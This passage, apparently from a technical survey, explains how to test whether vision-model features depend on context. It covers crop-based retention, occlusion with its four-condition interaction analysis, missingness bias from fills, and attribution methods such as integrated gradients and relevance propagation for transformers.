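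Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, replaced the segments with random rectangular crops, enlarged to the network's input size. They stack the activations of all the crops into a matrix $A$ and approximate it by two smaller matrices without negative entries:

$$A \approx U W^{\top}$$

The columns of $W$ are the concepts, and each row of $U$ shows how strongly one crop expresses each concept. The crops with the highest values in $U$ for a concept illustrate it. People who studied these explanations correctly predicted a husky-or-wolf classifier's answers 94 percent of the time, versus 62 percent for people without them. On a harder task with two species of fox, people with explanations did slightly worse than those without, at 52 percent versus 60.

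ACE and CRAFT build their concepts from regions that the network sees alone, so they can only find what the network responds to in such regions. Crops of mouths would not reveal a unit that responds to a mouth only when eyes and a nose are present. *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) has the same restriction for single neurons because it defines a neuron's concept as the set of crops that activate it most. Even those crops may activate the neuron far less than whole images do, and ranking crops only against each other would not show this.

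SAEs trained on patch tokens made hotspots easier to find, because each patch has its own activation and there is no coarse map to enlarge. In an example from Lim and colleagues, a patch showing a dog's nose activates a feature whose top images also show dogs' noses. Stevens and colleagues let a user mark patches in an image. Their software then adds up the SAE activations over those patches and finds other images that strongly activate the features with the highest totals. To test a feature's label, they change the feature's value inside the model and observe the output. This shows how the feature affects later layers, but not which pixels activated it.

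Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, saved the top 50 patches for each feature along with the full photographs they came from. This helps because the crops alone made the features look simpler than they were. One feature fired mainly on rear landing gear but sometimes on the engine region, and its top 50 patches all came from Boeing 737s. Some features have no patches to crop. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained SAEs on a CNN's pooled output and on a transformer's class token, and so had to estimate the relevant region from gradients. Any error in that estimate also affects the crop.

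In a transformer, even an exact hotspot can leave out the cause. In Han and colleagues' example, the hotspot is on bare floor, but the cause is the spilled pills.

### The crop test

The test itself is short:

1. Choose the feature and one number to measure, such as its highest activation anywhere in the image.
2. Run the model on the full image and record that number.
3. Cut out the hotspot, with a fixed rule for its size.
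4. Bring the crop to the model's input size by enlarging it or by padding it with a plain colour.
5. Run the model on the crop and record the same number.
6. Divide the crop's activation by the full image's. This ratio is the retention.
7. Repeat for many images, and for random crops treated in the same way.

In the earlier notation, retention is $a(R)/a(I)$, the ratio that defines a sufficient region, with the crop as $R$.

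In an invented example, a snout feature scores 10 on a photograph of a dog and 4 on a crop of the snout alone, so retention is 0.4. This shows that the crop, prepared in this way, was not enough to produce the full score. The other 6 may have come from the eyes, the ears or the park behind the dog, and covering those parts one at a time can help to find out. But the crop also changed the snout's size, sharpness and position, which may have lowered the score too.

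High retention is easier to interpret. If a tight crop scores 9 or 10 and random crops score near zero, the feature needs little outside the crop to activate on that image. The label "part of a dog" could still be correct. Retention can exceed 1, for example if something in the surroundings was suppressing the activation.

Retention can depend heavily on whether step 1 uses the feature's highest activation or its mean. Suppose the snout covers a 2 by 2 block of patches in a 14 by 14 grid, and the feature scores 10 on those four patches and zero elsewhere. Its mean activation over the 196 patches is about 0.2. Cropping a box 56 pixels wide around the snout and enlarging it to 224 pixels makes the snout cover an 8 by 8 block. If the feature now scores 4 on those 64 patches and zero elsewhere, its mean is about 1.3. Retention is 0.4 by the highest activation but 6.4 by the mean, which rose only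 because the snout covers more patches.

In an SAE, the encoder's offset and its cut-off at zero can exaggerate the effect of cropping. If the weighted sum before the offset is 15 on the full image and 9 on the crop, and the offset is −5, the activations are 10 and 4. The crop keeps 60 percent of the feature's input but only 40 percent of its activation. With an offset of −9, the crop's activation would be zero. In SAEs that cap the number of active features, a feature can also drop to zero because other features now have higher values, even if its own input hardly changed. Recording the value before the cut-off as well as after it reveals both problems.

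### What else moves retention

**Crop size.** A tight crop can cut off part of the pattern, which lowers retention for a purely local feature, while a loose crop raises retention by letting context back in. The threshold often sets the crop size unintentionally. In a 14 by 14 grid, Bau and colleagues' 0.5 percent threshold keeps about one patch per image on average, and one patch rarely holds a whole snout. In a CNN, each position in the activation map also has a receptive field larger than the image square beneath it, so cropping to that square removes pixels that a local feature may well use.

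Sharma's results suggest that the evidence for a feature can extend beyond its top patch. The aircraft classifier has a 7 by 7 map. Blurring the top patch lowered the feature's activation there by 0.31 on average, and blurring the 3 by 3 block around it lowered the activation by 1.58. The same blurs at random places lowered it by 0.03 and 0.29. A crop of the top patch alone would therefore have left out much of what these features used, though the experiment covered only eight hand-picked features. Sharma had already cropped the photographs to the aircraft, so much of the missing context was probably other parts of the aircraft.

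The sensible response is to test several crop sizes and plot retention against crop size. If retention stays nearly flat as the crop widens from a tight one, that suggests a local feature, but if it keeps rising until the crop includes the whole dog, that suggests the feature uses more than the snout.

Enlarging a 56-pixel crop to 224 pixels makes everything four times as wide. A 16-pixel patch then covers what used to be a 4-pixel square, so it looks smooth and lacks fine detail. A feature tuned to fur of a certain coarseness may stop firing, while one that failed to detect a distant snout may fire more. Ghorbani and colleagues stretched segments without preserving their proportions, and they caution that this works best with classifiers that tolerate changes in scale and shape. Their network tolerated some change in scale, since it grouped two car windows together although one was twice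 as big as the other.

Padding keeps the original scale but surrounds the crop with a hard edge and a large blank area. The grey that Ghorbani and colleagues used has the value 117.5, which Inception-V3 treats as zero, but the network still processes it as input. In *CRAFT*, Fel and colleagues criticise such fillers for adding artefacts and argue that enlarged crops are safer because modern networks are trained on crops. Whether they are safer depends on how tight the training crops were. A common recipe shrinks the image to 256 pixels on its shorter side and takes a random 224-pixel square, which keeps about three quarters of a square picture. This does not train the network on a small part, such as a snout, enlarged to fill the frame. Running the test with both padded and enlarged crops takes little compute, and if the two retentions differ a lot, neither is a good measure of context.

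**Position.** Enlarging the crop moves the hotspot to the middle of the frame, while padding lets the experimenter choose its position. A transformer's position vectors may cause a feature that responds more strongly in the lower half of the image to respond differently after the move. The crop should also keep its alignment with the transformer's patch grid, because some early features depend on how a pattern falls across patches. The crop may also carry subtler traces of its original position. *Dissecting Image Crops (2020)* describes a network that learned to tell, for some small patches but not others, which cell of a 4 by 4 grid the patch came from, relative to the centre of the lens. Other networks may not use these traces, but padding the crop so that it stays in its original place avoids the issue.

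A feature's top images are a biased sample. They rank highest partly because everything in them happened to suit the feature, so almost any edit will lower the activation. Trimming a thin strip from the edge of the full image, which should be harmless, gives a measure of this drop. If the trim lowers the activation by 20 percent, the best retention to expect from a crop is about 0.8. Adding images with moderate activations reduces the bias.

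**Random crops.** A feature may fire on any enlarged, slightly blurry picture. Random crops of the same size, prepared in the same way, measure this. If their average activation is $\bar{a}$, the retention above that baseline is

$$\frac{a(R) - \bar{a}}{a(I) - \bar{a}}$$

If random crops average 1, the snout crop's 0.4 falls to 0.33. If they average 3.5, it falls to 0.08, and the snout hardly matters more than any other piece of the image. The random crops should not overlap the hotspot, and some should come from images without a dog. In a close-up of a dog, a random crop often contains an ear or a paw, so a high score for that crop could be a real response to dogs.

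### How far local evidence can go

The strongest reason to expect high retention comes from networks that can't use context. Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, gave ResNet-50's final features a small receptive field, mainly by replacing 3-wide kernels with 1-wide ones, which don't take input from neighbouring positions. The resulting BagNets compute evidence for each class from every small patch separately and average it over the image, so the patches' positions don't affect the result.

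The network's top five guesses included the correct label for 87.6 percent of ImageNet pictures with patches 33 pixels wide, and for 80.5 percent with 17-pixel patches, which is about the same as AlexNet. VGG-16, an ordinary CNN, gets 90.1 percent. A 33-pixel patch covers about 2 percent of a 224-pixel image, and a 17-pixel patch covers just over half a percent.

The BagNets recognised flamingos by their beaks and book jackets by the text on them. They often recognised the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because anglers like to hold it up for the camera. This evidence is local in that it fits in a small patch, but the patch doesn't show the fish. A local feature can thus respond to something outside the labelled object.

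Brendel and Bethge then looked for signs that ordinary CNNs work in a similar way. They rearranged pictures into textures that keep the local patterns but destroy the layout. People found these very hard to recognise, but VGG-16 still scored 79.4 percent. Another test used the fact that, if separate parts of an image contribute independently, masking them all together should cost as much as the sum of masking each alone:

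$$\ell(x) - \ell\Big(x + \sum_i \delta_i\Big) = \sum_i \big(\ell(x) - \ell(x + \delta_i)\big)$$

Here $\ell$ is the score for a class and each $\delta_i$ masks one part. In BagNets the two sides are equal if the parts are far enough apart. In VGG-16 they were strongly correlated for parts more than about 30 pixels apart. BagNets also predicted which regions matter to other networks. Masking the 100 small patches that they rated highest cut ResNet-50's average confidence in its leading class to between 0.26 and 0.29. The best of four attribution methods applied to ResNet-50 cut it only to 0.38.

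ACE provides similar evidence. Ghorbani and colleagues scattered pieces of a class's four most important concepts over a blank image. Inception-V3 classified these images correctly more than 80 percent of the time for 20 of the 100 classes, and more than 40 percent of the time for over half of the classes.

None of this shows that the features of an ordinary network are local. BagNets are local because their architecture forces them to be. Their accuracy shows that small patches contain enough information for most of ImageNet, but a network with access to the whole image can solve the same task differently. Brendel and Bethge's comparisons suggest that better networks do, since distant parts interacted more in deeper, more accurate CNNs, and masking small patches hurt those networks less. Correlation is also a weak test of independence. If masking all the parts together always had exactly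 twice the summed effect of masking them separately, the correlation would be perfect even though the parts interact.

These experiments also measure class scores, which can fail to show how individual features respond. A snout feature might need the whole head to fire, while the network still recognises the dog from a patch of fur using other features. The crop test therefore has to be run on each feature separately. The networks compared were all CNNs trained on ImageNet labels, so the results are weak evidence about models such as CLIP, where Ro and colleagues found features of both local and wider scope.

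### When a crop gives a worse name

Some labelling methods use only crops. *CoSy (2024)*, a study of how to evaluate written labels for neurons, describes one called FALCON. It finds a neuron's top images, chooses a region in each with a gradient-based heatmap, and uses CLIP to compare the crops with a large collection of captions. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) object that this restricts the labels to local concepts. Their method, Describe-and-Dissect, uses both crops and whole images.

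To make the crops, it sets a separate threshold for each activation map by Otsu's method, which picks the value that best separates high activations from low ones. If $W_f$ and $W_b$ are the shares of positions above and below the threshold, and $\mu_f$ and $\mu_b$ their mean activations, the best threshold maximizes

$$W_b W_f (\mu_b - \mu_f)^2$$

It then draws boxes around the regions above the threshold and adds the crops to the pool of images. It ranks crops and whole images together by mean activation and sends the highest-ranked to a captioning model. A language model condenses the captions into candidate labels, which are then scored on newly generated pictures. Otsu's method will split nearly any map into high and low regions, so even a feature that fires evenly across an image gets a hotspot. If the network's usual preprocessing enlarges the crops, ranking by mean activation favours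 them for the reason given in the snout example.

Bai and colleagues found that some neurons need crops to get a good name, while others need whole images. Without crops, the captions often described things in the picture unrelated to the neuron. With only crops, other labels became too vague or wrong. For one neuron in the first of the network's four main stages, the crops suggested only "blue", while the whole images suggested "aquatic". For a neuron in the third stage, the crops were so small that the captions were wrong, and two whole images showed that the subject was dogs.

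"Aquatic" is a better name for the pictures, but it looks like a mistaken account of the neuron. By the receptive-field formula, an activation at the end of the first stage depends on an area only 35 pixels wide in ResNet-50 and 43 in ResNet-18, the two networks that Bai and colleagues mainly studied, so no single activation there can depend on a whole seascape. The neuron probably responds to blue, and pictures with a lot of blue tend to show water. The scoring step wouldn't reveal the mistake, because generated pictures of water are blue too.

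The dog neuron is harder to judge, because receptive fields in the third stage are more than 200 pixels wide and could cover the whole animal. The neuron may use the rest of the dog, or it may respond to a small piece of fur that the captioning model can't identify without seeing the rest. Retention would help to tell these apart, because if the small crops keep most of the activation, then the captioning model needed the context and the neuron did not.

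## Covering parts of the image to see what the feature needs

Occlusion covers one region of the image and measures how far the feature's activation falls. The uncovered pixels keep their size and position, so a drop can't come from enlarging or moving the hotspot, as it can in a crop test, which keeps only the hotspot. The drop can still come from whatever fills the covered region, which is the main difficulty with the method.

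### Sliding a patch across the image

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across photographs and ran an eight-layer CNN again at each position. They recorded the probability of the correct class and the total activation of one feature map in the fifth layer, choosing the map that responded most strongly to the uncovered photograph. If $P$ is the covered square, its effect on the feature is

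$$\Delta(P) = a(I) - a(I \setminus P)$$

Plotting $\Delta$ for every position of the square shows where the feature loses most.

In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the activation and the probability of "pomeranian" both fell when the square covered the dog's face. When the face was covered but a ball was still visible, the network predicted "tennis ball" instead. A class score is a poor substitute for the feature's own activation, as two other photographs show. In one, the strongest feature map responded to the text on a car, while the class score depended most on the wheel. In the other, the map responded to people's faces, while the class score depended on a dog.

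The experimenter has to choose the size of the square and the stride, which is how far it moves each time. Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014), in *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, used a small square and a short stride to estimate how much of the image each unit really uses. They studied two CNNs with the same architecture, one trained on ImageNet and one on Places, a collection of scene photographs. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most, out of 200,000. They covered 11 by 11 pixels at a time with random values, moving the square 3 pixels each time, which gave about 5,000 altered copies of each image. They then centred each resulting map on the unit's most active location and averaged the maps.

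| Layer | Width the architecture allows (pixels) | Measured width, Places network | Measured width, ImageNet network |
|---|---|---|---|
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 | 17.9 |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 | 36.7 |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 | 51.1 |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 | 60.4 |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 | 70.3 |

At the last of these layers, the measured region covers only about 14 percent of the area that the architecture allows. This is good evidence that CNN features depend on smaller regions than their full receptive fields, but the procedure probably underestimates context. Averaging the centred maps preserves an influence only if it tends to occur in the same direction and at the same distance from the hotspot. The influence of an eye above a mouth would remain after averaging, but that of a ball that could be anywhere on a lawn would mostly disappear. The square also covers only about a quarter of a percent of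 the image, so it would barely change the activation of a feature that responds to the lawn as a whole.

*Context-Aware Single-Shot Detector* (2017) gives an algorithm for a similar procedure, which adds up the absolute changes in activation. That is adequate for measuring how far influence reaches, but keeping the sign is better for explaining a feature, because covering something that suppresses the feature will raise its activation.

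Researchers still use the sliding patch to illustrate concepts. In *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models*, Mirhaji, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) explain bee classifications in terms of traits such as a green head or pollen on the hind legs. To show where a trait is, they divide the photograph into a grid, black out one cell at a time and highlight the cell whose removal gives the lowest score on a detector for that trait.

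This method always highlights the cell with the lowest score, even when the trait is absent or no cell makes much difference. If both hind legs carry pollen, blacking out either one may barely change the score, and the highlight could land somewhere irrelevant. Mirhaji and colleagues acknowledge that the highlights depend on the patch size, and did not measure how accurately the highlights locate the traits. Printing the size of the score drop beside each highlight would at least show which highlights are weakest.

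### Four conditions instead of two

The hypothetical snout feature from the crop test scored 10 on a photograph of a dog and 4 on the snout alone. By that measure, the snout accounts for 40 percent of the activation. Suppose the feature's score drops from 10 to 1 when a patch covers the snout. That would suggest the snout accounts for 90 percent.

Both measurements can be correct. Covering the snout removes what the snout contributes by itself, and also whatever the rest of the image contributes only when a snout is present. To separate the two, an experimenter needs all four combinations of hotspot and context. These are invented results for the snout feature:

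| | Context visible | Context covered |
|---|---|---|
| Hotspot visible | 10 | 4 |
| Hotspot covered | 1 | 0 |

Covering the hotspot removes 9 points and covering the context removes 6, which makes 15 points out of 10. The extra 5 points are the interaction, calculated in the same way as for an object and its scene in the brain recordings:

$$a(H,C) - a(H) - a(C) + a(\varnothing) = 10 - 4 - 1 + 0 = 5$$

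Here $H$ is the hotspot and $C$ is the context. Half of the full activation appears only when both are visible. We need both the 90 percent and the 40 percent figures to see this.

The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among its contributors, gives each region a single share. It averages what a region adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes last:

$$\phi_H = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(H) - a(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(H,C) - a(C)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(4) + \tfrac{1}{2}(9) = 6.5$$

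$$\phi_C = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(C) - a(\varnothing)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[a(H,C) - a(H)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(6) = 3.5$$

The shares add up to 10, the difference in activation between the full image and the fully covered one. Each share is the region's separate contribution plus half the interaction. Splitting the interaction equally is a convention, and no image in the experiment produces an activation of 6.5.

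The shares also don't show how much a feature depends on the combination of hotspot and context. If the hotspot alone scored 6.5 and the context alone 3.5, the shares would be the same, but the interaction would be zero. That feature would respond to the snout and the surroundings independently, whereas the one in the table responds largely to their combination. Anyone who reports Shapley shares should therefore also report the interaction, or else give the four activations.

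For an SAE feature, the cut-off at zero could produce this entire interaction. If the four values before the cut-off are 10, 4, 1 and −5, the snout always adds 9 and the context always adds 6. The interaction of 5 appears only because the encoder changes the −5 to 0.

It often helps to divide the context into regions, such as the rest of the dog and the background. Since these two regions and the snout can each be covered or shown, there are eight conditions. If the snout with the rest of the dog scores 9.5, and the snout with only the background scores 4, then nearly everything the context adds comes from the dog. "Snout on a dog" would then describe the feature better than "snout in a park". Each additional region doubles the number of conditions, so ten regions need 1,024.

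LIME, a widely used attribution method, avoids this growth by covering random combinations of regions and fitting a linear model to the results. The model's weights estimate each region's effect, averaged over many combinations. But the model has no interaction terms, so it would divide the snout feature's activation between regions without showing that half of it depends on those regions being visible together.

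### Images unlike any in the training data

Three of the four conditions use images that no camera would produce. If a network's training images contained no large black squares, its response to a covered image may be partly a response to the squares. This is the most serious objection to occlusion. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (Jain, Salman and colleagues, 2022) finds that the objection is justified and calls the effect missingness bias.

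They removed 16 by 16 pixel patches from 10,000 ImageNet photographs, in random order or in order of salience, a rough measure of how much each patch matters to a classifier. For ResNet-50, they painted the patches black. For ViT-S, a vision transformer of similar size, they dropped the patches' tokens before the first attention layer without replacing them. The remaining tokens kept their position vectors.

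With half of each photograph blacked out, ResNet-50's predictions were concentrated in a few classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. It labeled a photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which patches were missing. With only a quarter of the image black, its new predictions were already largely unrelated to the original ones. Predictions changed quickly even when the least salient patches were blacked out first, so losing important evidence can't be the whole explanation. ViT-S kept its original prediction far more often, and when its prediction did change, the new one was usually related to the original.

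Missingness bias also distorted explanations. Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight fill colours and compared the regions it ranked highest. For ResNet-50, rankings made with different colours agreed little better than random rankings did. Blacking out the regions that LIME ranked highest changed ResNet-50's answers about as fast as blacking out randomly chosen ones.

Part of the transformer's advantage came from its architecture. Even with black patches, ViT-S showed much less bias than ResNet-50, and dropping tokens reduced the bias further. Training with half the patches missing greatly reduced ResNet-50's bias but barely changed ViT-S. But retraining is a poor remedy for explaining a particular feature, because the retrained network has different weights and may not contain that feature.

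It can be hard to tell bias from real use of context. In another experiment, Jain and colleagues removed the people from 21,634 photographs and checked whether the models still named the other objects. ResNet-50's labels for those objects changed more than the transformer's. Black areas may have disturbed ResNet-50, but it may also have used people as evidence for other objects, such as a player for a tennis racket.

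Later papers agree that transformers cope better with missing parts of an image, but not on how much better. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows photographs that ResNet-50 misclassifies after masking but transformers still classify correctly after tokens are dropped. It concludes that dropping tokens causes no missingness bias, but a handful of examples is too little evidence for that. An image with half its tokens missing is also unlike most training images, even if no part of it is blacked out.

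Transformers can misclassify an image when some of its patches are blacked out. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) studied a transformer that detects tumours in brain scans. Masking irrelevant regions changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" while the tumour was still visible. Its answers still shifted towards "healthy" when they did not mask the central patches, where a tumour was most likely to be.

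Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes little compute. They train a linear adjustment to the model's outputs so that its prediction on a masked image matches its prediction on the full one. This often reduced the bias at least as much as retraining did. It is less useful for testing features, because it adjusts class scores and leaves the model's internal activations unchanged. It could also hide real dependence on the masked region, because it is trained to reproduce the original prediction even when the mask has removed the evidence for it.

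All these studies measured class predictions, so anyone testing a snout feature still has to measure that feature's own missingness bias.

### What to put in the gap

There is no neutral replacement for missing pixels. Each common choice leaves something behind or adds something new.

| Replacement | What remains of the covered region | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Black or grey | Its outline | The patches can look like objects themselves |
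| Mean colour | Its outline and average colour | The colour may resemble what it covers |
| Blur | Colours and rough layout | The feature may still detect the covered object |
| Inpainting, which generates plausible new content | Whatever the surroundings suggest | The new content may include the covered object |
| Dropped tokens | Nothing, except that some positions are empty | The activation at those positions no longer exists |

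With ResNet-50, Jain and colleagues found that filling the covered parts with the dataset's mean colour was hardly any better than using black. One random colour per image and a random colour for each pixel also gave very similar results. Blurring reduced the bias but didn't remove it. The improvement came partly from removing less information, since they could still roughly identify images that they had blurred all over.

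Plain fills can also fail to hide an object. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) ran LIME on a photograph of a band-aid with eight such fills, including black and several kinds of average colour. LIME did not rank the band-aid as the most important region with any of them. The paper explains that a fill can resemble the object's colour, and that a region's outline can reveal what it contained.

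*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) proposes noisy linear imputation, which is meant to make filled pixels less conspicuous. The paper tests this by training a second model to tell filled pixels from original ones. With half the pixels missing, the second model did much worse on these fills than when every missing pixel had the same fixed value. A fill that is hard to detect reveals less about the shape of the mask, though the filled image may still be unusual for the network.

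Inpainting gives the most natural images if the generator is good. Lindl and colleagues compared altered photographs with real ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much the distribution of a CNN's activations differs between two sets of images. Filling regions with their mean colour gave a distance of 30.5. The inpainting model LaMa gave 6.7, but an older one, DeepFill, gave 56.5.

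A good generator can also cause problems by painting the masked object back in. When Lindl and colleagues masked three rose hips, LaMa restored them from thin slivers of fruit left outside the mask. The classifier's confidence stayed high, so the fruit appeared not to matter. Widening the mask by 8 pixels removed the rose hips, and the confidence fell sharply. Averaged over 100 photographs, widening the mask by 3 pixels gave the best explanations, and wider masks did somewhat worse.

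In the four-condition design, inpainting works well for the condition that covers only the hotspot, because most of the image is available to guide the generator. It works poorly for the condition that covers the context, because a generator given only a snout has to fill in nearly the whole picture and may well paint the rest of the dog.

Dropping tokens has the opposite limitation. It works for showing the hotspot alone, but an experimenter who drops the hotspot's tokens can't read the activation there, and if every patch token is dropped, only the class token is left to measure. This isn't a problem for features of the class token. For features of patch tokens, a fill that keeps all the tokens allows the same measurement in all four conditions.

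The choice of fill for the covered pixels can reverse a conclusion. *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks* (Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff, 2024) reports that tests which rank attribution methods by covering pixels contradict one another, partly because they use different fills. A result that holds with only one fill is therefore weak evidence about the feature.

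### Overlapping cues and large masks

Covering one region at a time fails when another region can do the same job, as either snout can in the photograph of two dogs. If the highest activation is 10 with one snout or both and 0 with neither, the sliding patch produces a blank map. The interaction between the two snouts is

$$10 - 10 - 10 + 0 = -10$$

A negative interaction indicates that the cues overlap. Each snout gets a Shapley share of 5, which is more informative than the blank map, but two half-strength cues that add up would get the same shares.

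Covering both snouts together reveals the dependence, but the experimenter has to think of trying it. A search can help when it isn't obvious which parts to cover together. Zhou and colleagues removed segments from scene photographs one at a time, always choosing the segment whose removal lowered the correct class score least, and stopped when the network gave a wrong answer. In bedroom photographs, the bed remained in 87 percent of cases, the wall in 28 percent and the window in 21 percent. The same search works with a feature's activation in place of the class score. It finds one set of parts that is enough to activate the feature, though a different order of removal might leave a different set.

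Inpainting can create overlap between regions that had none. Lindl and colleagues point out that when an object spans two regions, inpainting may remove it only if both are covered, because the generator can rebuild one half from the other. A mask that follows the outline of the whole object avoids this problem.

Large masks cause a different error. A box 56 pixels wide takes up one sixteenth of a 224-pixel image, so covering the snout changes about 6 percent of the image and covering the context changes about 94 percent. The score of 4 for the snout alone is therefore the least trustworthy number in the table, and both the interaction and the shares depend on it. If the black surroundings had suppressed the feature by 3 points, the true score would be 7. The interaction would then be 2 instead of 5, and the shares would be 8 and 2 instead of 6.5 and 3.5.

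Two controls can reveal such an error. One is to use photographs where the snout appears against a plain wall and cover only the wall. The wall contains little evidence about dogs, so a large drop would suggest that the fill is disturbing the feature. The other is to replace the snout with a piece of an unrelated photograph and cover everything else. If that scores well above zero, the feature is responding to a small picture in a black frame, and the 4 partly reflects that response rather than a response to the snout.

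The natural comparison for a mask that covers only the hotspot is a mask of the same size and shape elsewhere in the image. For scattered pixels, *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) covers a random subset of the pixels that an attribution method ranks highest, and compares the result with covering random pixels across the whole image. Both masks are scattered, so a faster decline when the top-ranked pixels are covered is more likely to reflect the information they held.

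In *Unsupervised discovery of Interpretable Visual Concepts*, Mazini Rodrigues, Boutry and Najman (2023) judge an occlusion by how it changes an image's relation to other images. They expect that covering parts of an image without the concept should leave this relation intact, even if the model's prediction changes. One way to apply this to a single feature is to rank a set of photographs by activation, cover part of one and see whether it moves in the ranking. Photographs without the concept help check whether the mask itself affects the feature. For a dog feature, this would be the case if covering the grass in a photograph without dogs moved the photograph far up or down the ranking.

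The shape of the mask matters as well as its area. Jain and colleagues found less bias with very large patches than with small ones, perhaps because a few big blocks look less like a grid of scattered squares. It makes sense, then, to cover the context in large connected pieces and to increase the covered share in steps. A sudden drop in activation after the first few scattered patches, wherever they are, suggests that the feature is reacting to the fill. A drop that comes only when the dog's eyes and ears are covered is better evidence that the feature depends on them.

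Suppose the snout alone scores 4 with black surroundings, 5 with mean colour and 7 with blur, while the other three conditions stay the same. The interaction is then 5, 4 or 2, respectively. The interaction measured with blur is probably too low, because blur leaves some of the dog visible. All three results support the claim that this feature uses context, but they vary too much to show that context supplies exactly half of the activation.

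## Tracing a transformer feature back to the image

Occlusion can show that a feature depends on something outside its hotspot, but the experimenter must choose which regions to cover. Attribution scores every patch at once. It is most useful in transformers, where the cause of an activation can lie anywhere in the image.

Each attention layer adds information from other tokens, so a patch token in a late layer may not describe its own patch. For example, if a token keeps 90 percent of its content at every layer and takes the rest from other tokens, then after 12 layers only $0.9^{12}$, or about 28 percent, of its content comes directly from its own patch.

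Attention rollout does this calculation with a model's real attention weights. As *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes it, rollout averages each layer's weight matrix $A^{(l)}$ with the identity matrix $I$, which represents the content that the token carries over, and multiplies the results:

$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{l=1}^{L} \frac{A^{(l)} + I}{2}$$

Rollout roughly shows how much mixing there is, but it can't explain a particular feature, because every feature at a given token gets the same map. It also ignores the values that the attention weights multiply.

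### Causal Feature Explanation

Han and colleagues' method, Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), traces one feature at a time:

1. Choose an SAE feature, an image and the token where the feature's activation is highest.
2. Treat that single activation as the output to explain.
3. Work back through the SAE encoder to the token's vector.
4. Continue back through the transformer's layers to the input patches.
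5. Collect the patch scores into a map.

The map is the feature's effective receptive field on that image:

$$\text{ERF}_k(I) = \{(p,\, A(p \mid z_k, I)) : p \in I\}$$

Here $z_k$ is the activation of feature $k$, and $A$ is the score of patch $p$. Luo and colleagues used the term "effective receptive field" for the region that typically influences a unit in a CNN. In CaFE, the effective receptive field is specific to one image and can consist of scattered patches far from the hotspot.

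Several attribution methods can do steps 3 and 4. Han and colleagues compared plain gradients, KernelSHAP (which estimates Shapley values by sampling), integrated gradients and a form of relevance propagation designed for attention.

**Integrated gradients.** A gradient measures how much the activation would change if the input changed slightly. This can miss a cause entirely. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is zero, although $x$ produced the whole rise. Their remedy is to start from a baseline $x'$, such as a black image, fade in the real image $x$ and add up the gradients along the way:

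$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The scores add up to the activation $F$ on the image minus its value on the baseline. Calculating them takes 20 to 300 runs of the model.

The invented snout feature from the occlusion tests illustrates the method. Before negative values are set to zero, the feature's value is −5 on a blank image. The snout adds 9 and the context adds 6, for an activation of 10. As both fade in together, the feature stays at zero for the first third of the path. Over the other two thirds, the snout contributes $9 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 6$ and the context $6 \times \tfrac{2}{3} = 4$. The Shapley shares were 6.5 and 3.5 because the Shapley rule divides the interaction differently.

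Integrated gradients and the Shapley value can divide credit very differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of its two inputs. When the inputs are 1 and 3, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the 1, while the Shapley value splits it equally. So if a feature responds only when an image contains both a face and some pills, an integrated gradients map could highlight just one of them.

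**Relevance propagation.** Layer-wise relevance propagation needs no baseline. It treats the activation as a quantity of relevance and passes it back one layer at a time, giving each input a share in proportion to its contribution:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{z_j} R_j$$

Here $z_{ij}$ is the contribution of input $i$ to unit $j$, and $z_j$ is the total. Attention needs a further rule, because the model computes both the attention weights and the values from the image. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) divides the relevance equally between the weights and the values.

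Suppose a token attends to itself with a weight of 0.8 and to a distant token with a weight of 0.2, and one entry of their value vectors is 5 and 30, respectively. The contributions are 4 and 6, so the distant token matters more despite its smaller weight. If the output has a relevance of 10, it is split equally between the values and the weights, so the two values receive 2 and 3, as do the two weights. The weights' relevance then goes back to the queries and keys that determined them. The procedure takes about as long as a single backward pass. In vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues also use a variant of the basic rule that reduces noise.

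Under the equal split, the share each input receives depends on the order of multiplication. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4. The inputs receive 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. The output is 24 either way, and setting any input to zero would remove all of it.

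You et al. also compared AttnLRP's scores with the effect of removing words one at a time from the input to BERT, a language model. An older variant that passes relevance only through the values agreed better with removal, even though AttnLRP does better on insertion and deletion tests. The result may not carry over to images, but it shows that success on an insertion test doesn't guarantee agreement with removal.

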